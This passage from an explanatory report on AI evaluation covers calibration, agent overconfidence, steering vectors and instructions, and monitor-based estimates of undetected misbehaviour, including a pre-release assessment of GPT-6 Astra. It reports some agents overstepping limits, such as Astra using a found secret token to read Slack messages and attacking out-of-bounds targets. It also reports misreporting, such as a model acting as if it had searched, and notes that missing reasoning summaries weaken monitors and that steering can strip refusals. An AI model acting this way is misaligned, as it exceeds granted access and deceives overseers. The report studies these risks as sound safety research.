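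*Pinocchio* (2026), which trains one estimator to score answers from many models, reports the strongest results. Its AUC was 0.875 on benchmarks left out of its training, almost the same as the 0.877 on those included. On 13 models it had never seen, among them GPT-6 Astra, the average AUC was 0.814. But AUC here measures how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, not whether the scores are calibrated. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but turn "80% sure" into "40% sure". An estimator like this could help a company decide which answers to check first on a new task, but the company would still need marked answers from that task to know how many of the "80%" answers are right.

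### Calibration in many groups at once

Multicalibration addresses the pooling problem by requiring a predictor to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), a paper about discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Such predictions can be right on average but systematically wrong for a minority. For a language model, the groups could be tasks or topics, and a question about drug regulation could belong to both medicine and law.

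In the version that Fedorova and colleagues use, the error for a group g is

error(g) = Σᵥ P(f = v | g) × (v − P(correct | f = v, g))²

where f is the predicted confidence and v runs over its possible values. This is like ECE within one group, but with squared gaps. The predictor is multicalibrated if error(g) is at most α / P(g) for every group, where α is a small tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of the data.

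One way to calibrate a model within each group is to find the combination of group and confidence level that contributes the most error, replace the confidence there with the actual success rate, and repeat until every group is within the limit. In the pooling example, with "easy" and "hard" as the groups, this takes two steps, which change the 80% to 95% for easy questions and 65% for hard ones.

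The 2017 paper proves that such a predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The limit on the gap is looser for smaller groups. If α is 0.0001, a group with half the data can have a typical gap of at most 1.4 percentage points, while a group with 1% of the data can have one of up to 10 points. The guarantee covers only averages within the listed groups, not single answers or unlisted groups, so it can't close a task-coverage gap.

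The method needs enough answers marked right or wrong in every group, and they must be typical of the work the model will do. If a company had ten tasks and ten confidence levels and wanted 50 marked answers for each combination, it would need 5,000. Doctors might have to mark the answers to health questions. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that another language model could mark any unmarked answers, but warn that its judgements may not match people's.

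They also found that groups can be defined by features of the reasoning as well as by subject. They had a language model answer simple questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, and used the answers to form more groups. Adding these to the topic groups lowered the mean squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with a repair that used no groups, even though this method used no topic information.

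This is likely because the same signs of doubt mean similar things in different subjects. In all six topics the researchers plotted, a predictor calibrated without groups was too confident about answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty, and not confident enough about the others. A correction based on these signs might carry over to new tasks better than one based on topics. Predictors that used the signs transferred well between the benchmarks, though each still worked best on its own benchmark. The approach depends on a chain of thought that shows these signs, so it may become less useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

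### Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

On a long task, small errors in confidence can compound. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps in a row to succeed, can't correct a failed step, and believes each step has a 99% chance of working. It should expect to succeed 82% of the time. If the real chance per step is 95%, it will succeed only 36% of the time. Being four points too confident about each step makes it 46 points too confident about the whole task. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, but Hu and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may fail to do so, because it doesn't check its work, look something up or ask for help.

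In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success after finishing a task. A Gemini agent predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Agents asked to look for bugs in the work tended to be the best calibrated, but they were still somewhat overconfident. If an agent answers yes to "are you sure?" at the end of a coding job, that is therefore weak evidence that the code works.

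Training can help here too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that, without special training, the stated confidence of smaller models hardly predicts how a long task will end. The researchers trained agents to state, at each step, how likely they were to complete the whole task. The training method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so the outcomes serve as labels and no separate labelling is needed. After training, even a weak agent's confidence was a reliable early sign of success or failure, so a person could step in before the agent finished.

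This worked in several environments, but that doesn't show that a signal trained in one environment is reliable in another. The automatic labels also require tasks whose outcome a program can check. The company could train its coding agent this way because tests pass or fail within minutes, but it may never learn whether most of the assistant's health advice was right.

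## Which behaviours can be steered, and on which tasks?

If a company's assistant is too sure of its health answers, the company can write an instruction, such as "tell the user when you are unsure", or intervene inside the model with a steering vector. Instructions work better for most purposes, though not all. A steering vector that works on average can still push the model the wrong way on many individual inputs.

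### How a steering vector works

As a model reads text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. A steering vector changes the activation h at a chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is a single number that sets the strength.

Researchers usually compute v from contrasting examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. They ran the model on each question with each answer attached, recorded the activation at the answer, and averaged the differences:

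v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer to question i that shows the behaviour, aᵢ⁻ is the one for the other answer, and N is the number of questions. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If one question gives a⁺ = (3, 5) and a⁻ = (1, 4), the difference is (2, 1). If another gives (2, 6) and (2, 3), the difference is (0, 3). The average difference is v = (1, 2), and steering with α = 0.5 adds (0.5, 1) to the activation.

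A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that as α increased, the target trait grew stronger at first and then weaker, while the text became steadily less coherent and less relevant to the question. Developers therefore usually try several values and keep the best.

Steering vectors add little computation and take up no space in the prompt, but they require access to the model's activations. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's interface normally has to rely on instructions instead. The need for access is also why the evidence on steering vectors comes from open models, most of them small.

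### Some inputs move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using 40 datasets, nearly every one about a single behaviour or attitude. They took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and measured how fast this gap grew as α rose from −1.5 to 1.5. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and in several datasets the gap shrank for almost half the inputs.

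A steering vector can have a positive average effect even if it lowers the gap on many inputs. Suppose a vector raises the gap by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. Its average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8, the same as for a vector that raises the gap by 0.8 on every input. If the behaviour were sending people with chest pain to the emergency services, the first vector would make the assistant less likely to send four in ten of them.

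A push the wrong way doesn't always change the answer. If it lowers an input's gap from +5 to +4, the model is still more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one. The answer is most likely to change when the gap starts just above zero, so a developer needs to know the inputs' starting gaps as well as how many inputs move the wrong way.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. For some behaviours, the vector worked better when the target answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". For many datasets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

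Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This is the weak pattern, although the evidence comes from only two models. The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. That is a problem, because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

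Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but none of the seven prompt styles clearly worked best, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to make a hard-to-steer behaviour steerable.

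### Can anyone predict which behaviours will work?

Braun and colleagues found two signs in the activations of how well steering works. One is whether the differences between paired training activations point in similar directions. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point opposite ways. When the directions were more similar, steering had a larger effect and fewer inputs moved the wrong way.

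If half the pairs differ in one direction and half in nearly the opposite one, the average difference is short and describes neither half well. Adding it to the activations could then help on some inputs and hurt on others.

The other sign is how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. They formed two tight clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlapped for the others. Braun (2025) argues in a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

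Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, they found essentially no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. But they measured the distance between the average positive and average negative example, while Braun and colleagues compared that distance with the spread of the examples. Suppose the averages are 2 units apart for each of two behaviours. If examples of the first behaviour typically lie 0.5 units from their average, the positive and negative clusters hardly overlap. If examples of the second typically lie 4 units away, the clusters overlap almost completely. Bas and Novak's measure would be the same for both behaviours, but Braun and colleagues' would differ.

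The studies also tested different kinds of output. Braun and colleagues measured the model's scores for two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak had another model grade free text. A developer could use agreement between the training pairs as a quick first check, but nobody has shown that it predicts whether steering will work in the longer answers that an assistant writes.

### Traits, identities and exact words

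The kind of behaviour makes a large difference. Bas and Novak compared steering with a plain instruction on the same model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Target | Steering vector | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of character, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

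These results suggest that steering can amplify a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires. The model has that knowledge, since it plays Marie Curie well when asked, but adding one fixed direction evidently doesn't bring it out.

These scores measure only how strongly the target behaviour appeared. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with instructions, so even steering's narrow lead on personality may not be worth the loss in coherence. The results on misaligned behaviour also raise a security concern. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than an instruction on hallucination, so someone with access to a model's activations may be able to bring out failures that are hard to get by asking.

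SteerEval, a test by Xu and colleagues, sets the same aim at three levels of detail and covers personality, sentiment and features of language. The table gives their personality scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, for how well the text expressed the target. The simple vector is an average of differences, as above, and the trained vector is learned from preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | Method | General trait | Manner of expression | Exact word |
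|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | simple vector | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.05 |
| | trained vector | 3.15 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| | instruction | 2.57 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | simple vector | 2.51 | 2.87 | 0.07 |
| | trained vector | 2.91 | 3.48 | 1.03 |
| | instruction | 2.07 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | simple vector | 2.77 | 3.00 | 0.07 |
| | trained vector | 2.70 | 3.05 | 0.82 |
| | instruction | 2.41 | 2.30 | 3.03 |

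Control weakens unevenly as the goal becomes more specific. On personality, both kinds of vector control the manner of expression at least as well as the general trait, but do much worse when the target is an exact word. Both control the general trait better than the instruction does on all three models. Training the vector improves control over exact words, though much more on Gemma than on the other two.

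The subject mattered much less than the level of detail. Across models and levels, the trained vector's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, averaged 2.43 for personality, 2.37 for sentiment and 2.25 for language features. SteerEval tests only single questions with one target at a time, so it doesn't show whether a trait would last through a long conversation or combine well with another.

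Steering a model to use an exact word may be difficult because the same vector acts on one token after another. That suits a quality that runs through the whole text, but a word or phrase has to appear at the right moment and then stop. One later test fits this explanation, because vectors could often make a model write in lowercase, which applies to every word, but never made it end with a fixed sentence. The explanation doesn't account for why Bas and Novak could steer double spacing but often not capital letters, since both run through the whole text.

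### Does one method work across domains?

That later test comes from *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far. It tested three small models in five domains: following instructions, using software tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening the reasoning, and judging whether an agent's next action is safe. For each model, it compared a plain instruction with five or six internal methods. Most of these methods add a vector, and they differ in how they find it and where they apply it.

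The table shows success rates in percent on six of the tests. The first number in each cell is for the instruction and the second is for whichever internal method did best.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a format rule | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First decision about a tool | 40.5 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 29.2 | 65.7 / 46.3 |
| First decision and follow-up | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
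| Tool use over several turns | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 79.3 / 84.3 | 52.1 / 51.8 | 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Judging safety | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

Instructions outperform internal steering by more than 50 points on format rules. Internal steering does better on multi-turn tool use for all three models, but the margins are small and all the success rates are low. On Gemma, it succeeds in 7 of 600 conversations, compared with 6 for instructions. The safety results are also less impressive than they look, because the model only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", and random guessing would be right half the time.

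The comparison also favours the internal methods, because the second number is always the best result from several of them. No single method was best on every task. On Qwen, a method based on the differences between paired activations came first on safety and multi-turn tool use. Another, which takes its direction from a trained classifier, came first on mathematics but left the safety score unchanged from the score without steering, so a developer who chose a method by its mathematics results would have chosen the wrong one for safety.

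Even within mathematics, gains did not carry over reliably. The researchers computed their vectors from one set of problems and tested them on two sets of competition problems. On Qwen, the paired-difference method raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 8 out of 30 on one competition but made no difference on the other. On Llama, it slightly reduced performance on the first competition and improved it on the second.

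Steering can also achieve its immediate aim but make the model worse at the task. The internal method that shortened Llama's reasoning most cut it by 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. An instruction to be brief cut the reasoning by 30%, and 47% of the answers were still correct. In the tool test, Qwen made slightly better first decisions with one method than with an instruction, but it was less likely to complete the job once the user had supplied the missing details.

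### How reliable are instructions?

Instructions also often fail. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test that adds one to three simple instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems. An instruction might forbid commas or require a certain closing phrase, and a program checks whether the model complied. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems. The models complied most often on the easiest problems, which are school-level.

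In a paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Fu and colleagues describe a tension between reasoning ability and control that appears when a single model changes. But across the 23 models, those that were better at solving the mathematics problems also tended to be better at following the instructions, with a correlation of about +0.77.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average score on mathematics tests from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of MathIF problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Longer reasoning also reduced compliance. Another model followed every instruction on 19.1% of problems when trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response, compared with 14.3% when the limit was about 8,000, although the longer limit made it much better at mathematics.

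The researchers suspect that a long chain of thought puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Newer results suggest instead that reasoning helps models follow instructions. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way and the final answer must meet them all. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on format rules from 22.3% to 37.6%. In conversations of up to ten turns, models followed rules from the first message as often as recent ones. *The Instruction Gap* (2026), which covers questions about company documents, also reports that models with reasoning broke fewer instructions. GPT-5 broke the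 fewest, 660, while Gemini 2.0 Flash broke 1,330.

These findings are compatible. Fu and colleagues varied how much a model had trained on mathematics and how long it reasoned about a mathematics problem. In *ComplexIF*, the model can use its reasoning to plan an answer that follows the rules and then check it. More reasoning may therefore help when the model reasons about the instruction and hurt when it reasons about something else. Instructions about the chain of thought are harder still to follow, and in *ReasonIF* (2025) every open model followed less than a quarter of them.

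The type of instruction matters as much when steering with instructions as it does with vectors, but in a different way. In *ComplexIF*, the models met 90.6% of requirements about meaning, such as keeping up a persona, but only 37.5% of format rules, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on format rules, met all of them in only 48.4% of conversations. So instructions control exact wording better than vectors do, but still not reliably.

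Small failure rates add up across instructions, as they do across the steps of a long task. In *ComplexIF*, the average success rate on format rules fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three, although each individual rule was about as likely to be followed as before.

The models ranked similarly on both types of requirement, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on format and Claude Opus 4.6 on meaning. Part of Claude's lead may arise because, for the requirements about meaning, the researchers kept only tasks that Claude had solved.

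Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found a much larger change with newer models. They asked for documents on a given topic. In one version, the prompt included an outline, and each instruction applied to one section. In the other, there was no outline, and every instruction applied to the whole document. These are the average scores of four of the models, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Instructions for single sections | Instructions for the whole document |
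|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 leads the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 0.37 when the instructions apply to single sections, but the lead disappears when they apply to the whole document. The strong pattern therefore appears here between two ways of asking for the same kind of document. The number of instructions doesn't explain the drop in the closed models' scores, since the prompts without an outline contained far fewer.

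Models with similar average scores failed on different kinds of instructions. Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on instructions about code samples, while three other frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. A language model judged compliance with many of the instructions in this test, and it agreed only moderately with human judges, so small gaps between scores mean little.

### Do methods that adapt to the input help?

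A fixed α pushes equally hard on every input, including those that need no push. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead calculate the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) v

The term in brackets replaces α. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight from the list c, then adds up the results and a constant. The strength can therefore change from one token to the next and become negative. The method learns c from about ten example answers per task.

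The tests covered 11 tasks and four models, with 50 prompts per task. The table gives average success rates in percent for six of the tasks. The instruction column shows results for the unsteered model when the prompt states the task.

| Task | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
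| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 | 81.5 |
| Making a text more positive | 86.0 | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 | 53.5 |
| Answering harmful requests | 62.0 | 80.3 | 8.5 |

Adaptive strength helped most on the tasks where fixed strength did badly, so it reduced the variation between tasks. Average success over all 11 tasks ranged from 42% to 95% with a fixed strength and from 62.5% to 94.5% with an adaptive one. Instructions still did better on the first three tasks in the table.

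Steering has the clearest advantage over instructions in the last two rows, where it changes whether the model refuses. Developers train models not to answer harmful requests, and an instruction rarely overcomes that training, but a steering vector often does. Steering can make a model refuse more reliably or remove its refusals, which matters for any model with public weights because its users can apply steering themselves.

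The adaptive method didn't always reduce the variation between models. On translation, it succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on the three larger models and 8% of the time on the smallest, a wider spread than with a fixed strength. An earlier adaptive method, which uses a classifier to decide when to steer, did about as well as a fixed strength on average. The study reports success rates, so it doesn't show whether fewer inputs move the wrong way.

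With adaptive strength, random directions used in place of v were competitive on six of the 11 tasks, though they did clearly worse on average. This complicates the geometric explanation of steerability because it means a vector can steer a model successfully without representing the behaviour, at least when the method also learns how strongly to apply the vector.

Adaptive steering can also badly damage performance on other tasks. When Hsu and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse toxic requests, the model's success rate on general knowledge questions fell by 88 percentage points, while steering at a fixed strength lowered it by 6. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the adaptive method raised the same score by 14 points and the fixed one lowered it by 28. A company that steered its assistant to refuse more toxic requests would therefore have to retest the assistant's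 health answers and code on the exact model it uses.

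## What can tests on some tasks show about the risk on others?

A company can retest its assistant on coding and health questions after every change, but it can't test everything its staff might ask for. It has to judge the risk on untested tasks from the results it has. How much it can learn from those results depends on how it combines them and what it assumes about the untested tasks.

### Adding up undetected misbehaviour

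The misbehaviour that a monitor misses is especially dangerous because nobody steps in to block or correct it. Its rate per use is

undetected rate = Σ w × p × (1 − r)

The sum runs over all tasks. For each task, w is its share of use, p is how often the model misbehaves on it, and r is the monitor's recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. Take an invented assistant that has two tasks:

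| | Share of use | Misbehaviour rate | Recall | Undetected cases per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 99% | 0.01% | 95% | 5 |
| Task B | 1% | 1% | 30% | 70 |
| Total | 100% | | | 75 |

Task B accounts for 70 of the 75 undetected cases but only 1% of use, which the averages don't show. Weighted by use, the misbehaviour rate is 0.0199% and the recall is 94.35%, so the monitor seems to miss 5.65% of cases. Multiplying 0.0199% by 5.65% gives about 11 undetected cases per million, roughly a seventh of the true figure.

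It is a mistake to weight the monitor's recall by how often each task is used, because task A then gets 99% of the weight although about half of all the misbehaviour happens on task B. In a million uses, the model misbehaves about 99 times on A and 100 times on B, and the monitor catches 94 and 30 of these. Its recall over all misbehaviour is therefore 62%, which is the correct figure to multiply by. Averages weighted by use understate the risk whenever the monitor tends to be worse on the tasks where the model misbehaves more often.

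The breakdown also shows where better monitoring would help. A perfect monitor on task A would remove 5 undetected cases per million, while raising recall on task B from 30% to 65% would remove 35.

### What a clean test record proves

To use the formula, a company needs a misbehaviour rate for each task, and often its tests find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

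(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. To be equally confident that the rate is at most one in a million, it would need three million trials without a failure.

This limit holds only for the task that the company tested, and only if the trials are independent and typical of how people use the model for that task. Ten rewordings of one prompt are not independent trials. Failures that nobody notices are also counted as clean trials. If the grader catches only a share r of failures, the limit for n apparently clean trials becomes 3 / (n × r). For example, if the grader catches 30% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials give a limit of 0.33%.

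If a company calculates such a limit for each of ten tasks, and each limit has a 5% risk of being wrong, the risk that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, it needs 99.5% confidence in each, which raises each limit from 3 / n to 5.3 / n.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a more cautious version of the 3 / n rule when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their audit was certain to notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than 0.00286%, or about 20 cases in the sample. The 3 / n rule would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it assumes that the audit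 never misses a case. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4, the model they were checking.

### Tasks that nobody has tested

Suppose a company's tests limit the failure rate to 0.1% on the tasks that make up 95% of use, and nobody has tested the other 5%. For all the tests show, the model could fail every time on the untested part, so the overall limit is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Ten times as much testing on the same tasks would only lower this limit on the overall failure rate to 5.0%. Thirty trials drawn at random from the untested 5%, all without a failure, would limit the failure rate there to about 10% and the overall rate to about 0.6%. Confidence in the overall limit would be slightly lower, since the limits for the tested and untested tasks both have to hold.

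Few people would expect a model that rarely fails elsewhere to fail every time on a new task. The company could use this intuition by assuming that the failure rate on untested tasks is at most k times the limit on the tested ones. The overall limit then falls from 5.1% to about 0.15% if k is 10, or to about 0.6% if k is 100. The company would have to defend its choice of k.

A developer could check how well tests on some tasks predict failure rates on others by setting aside some of the tested tasks, predicting their failure rates from the rest and measuring the largest error. It could also pick test tasks at random from a list of everything people do with the model. The 3 / n rule then applies, with n as the number of tasks instead of trials. If 60 randomly chosen tasks all stay below some failure rate, then with 95% confidence at most about 5% of the tasks on the list exceed it. With only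 eight tasks, up to 31% of the list could exceed the rate, however many trials each task gets. Developers also rarely choose test tasks at random, because they need tasks that they know how to grade.

The risk can differ by more than a factor of 10 even between closely related tasks. In the AISI hacking challenges described earlier, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets about thirty times as often when the rules didn't mention internet access as when they prohibited it more explicitly.

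The company could avoid an untested remainder by drawing its trials at random from all use. Then 3,000 trials with no failures would put an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall failure rate, without any assumption about k. But only about 30 of those trials would come from a task with 1% of use, such as task B, so the upper limit for that task alone would still be about 10%.

### Why shares of use can mislead

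Even when the overall rate of undetected misbehaviour is low, the risk can be high if someone deliberately picks the weakest task. In the two-task example, the chance of undetected misbehaviour per use is 0.0005% on task A and 0.7% on task B. A person trying to get the model to misbehave unnoticed would have an even chance of succeeding within about 100 attempts on B, compared with almost 140,000 on A. The risk from such a person depends on the weakest task, however small its share of ordinary use. A skilled attacker would probably also raise the misbehaviour rate itself.

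Counting cases also treats all failures as equally bad. A wrong dose can injure someone, while a badly formatted report wastes a few minutes. To allow for this, a company can multiply each term in the formula by the harm a failure would do. A task that makes up a thousandth of all use then adds about as much to the total as all the other tasks together, if it fails at the same rate as they do and each failure is a thousand times as harmful.

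How often people use a model for each task also changes after release. If task B grew from 1% to 3% of use, the undetected cases would rise from 75 to about 215 per million, even with the same model and monitor.

What people use a model for can change within a few months. Anthropic (2026) found that between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer website and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of student holidays and an influx of casual users. The ten most common tasks made up only 19% of conversations in February, down from 24%, so a developer that tested just those ten would have left about four fifths of use untested.

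The mix even varies within a week. In a June report based on daily samples, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Claude most often produced explanations (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

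New features can speed up changes in how people use AI models. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after an image tool came out in April. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing uses at work. Astra gained a new kind of work within a month of its release, when OpenAI launched always-on agents that run on it.

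These figures can't be used directly as values of w in the formula. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates technical work, where a model is most likely to have tools that let it do damage directly. A category as broad as "explanations" also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do.

In the March report, almost all the tasks in the February sample had already appeared in earlier samples, so the tasks' shares of use changed more than the list of tasks did. A developer that has measured p and r for each task can therefore update the shares as use changes without repeating every test.

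### Forecasting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues studied a way to test a new model on the work people are likely to give it. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measures how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Because the conversations are a random sample, they can include tasks that nobody thought to test.

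The researchers compared the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates after three models in the GPT-5 series came out. Across the 60 comparisons, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content, such as hate speech, changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. Tests made of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly correctly predicted only 7. Results on deliberately hard cases can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

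The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation did. The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

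Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using conversations from the previous model, the largest error was only about a factor of 2.5. Even public chats from 2023 and 2024 gave forecasts off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. This supports the assumption that ordinary changes in chat use don't alter the overall rates much, but it doesn't show that any two tasks have similar rates, because differences between tasks can cancel out in the total.

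The study of chat also left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files. It warns against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what models can do. Simulations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### What the GPT-6 Astra assessment covers

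OpenAI used the same method on agents before it released Astra. Astra and Sol each produced the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and another model simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers serious and unexpected actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

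Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Flags for searching for credentials were more common for Astra than for Sol, even though Astra had fewer flags overall.

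Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks an action that seems to be part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3 / n rule, the upper bound on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

The simulation covers engineering work inside OpenAI. It does not cover health questions or use by the company's customers, who may give Astra different tasks, permissions and instructions. OpenAI describes the results as more useful for judging internal risk than external safety. Each run also covers only one turn, so a problem that builds up over several exchanges may not appear.

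The comparison is also weak because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative than Sol's. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Sol and Astra could have misbehaved equally often only if the monitor's recall on Astra was less than half its recall on Sol. That seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which are usually visible without the chain of thought, but a smaller difference in recall could explain part of the improvement.

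There is less independent evidence on monitorability. AISI completed four tests of Astra in this area, covering mathematics without written reasoning, CoT controllability, how legible Astra's reasoning was, and whether summaries of the reasoning were available. It could not complete its tests of monitorability on agentic work, where the model uses tools over many steps. OpenAI ran such tests, including the sabotage test described earlier. AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

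The fourth test revealed a problem for outside monitors, which may have to rely on summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour with a summary and 40% without one would catch only 50% overall if 80% of the summaries were missing. This finding is about the interface AISI used. It doesn't show that OpenAI's own monitor, which reads the full chain of thought, has the same problem, or how often summaries are missing on other tasks.

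According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. That description would not cover advice about medicines that Astra gives without using a tool, even if the monitor has high recall on the use it does cover.

### Do safety properties carry over between tasks?

These gaps would matter less if good behaviour on some tasks made good behaviour on others likely. There is a reasonable case that it does, because developers train models on more than lists of forbidden acts. OpenAI, for example, uses many varied examples to teach Astra general principles, aiming to develop judgement that it can apply in new situations. A model that has learned to stay within its authority might do so whether it is editing code or booking a flight. Untested tasks would then resemble tested ones, and a small value of k would be justified.

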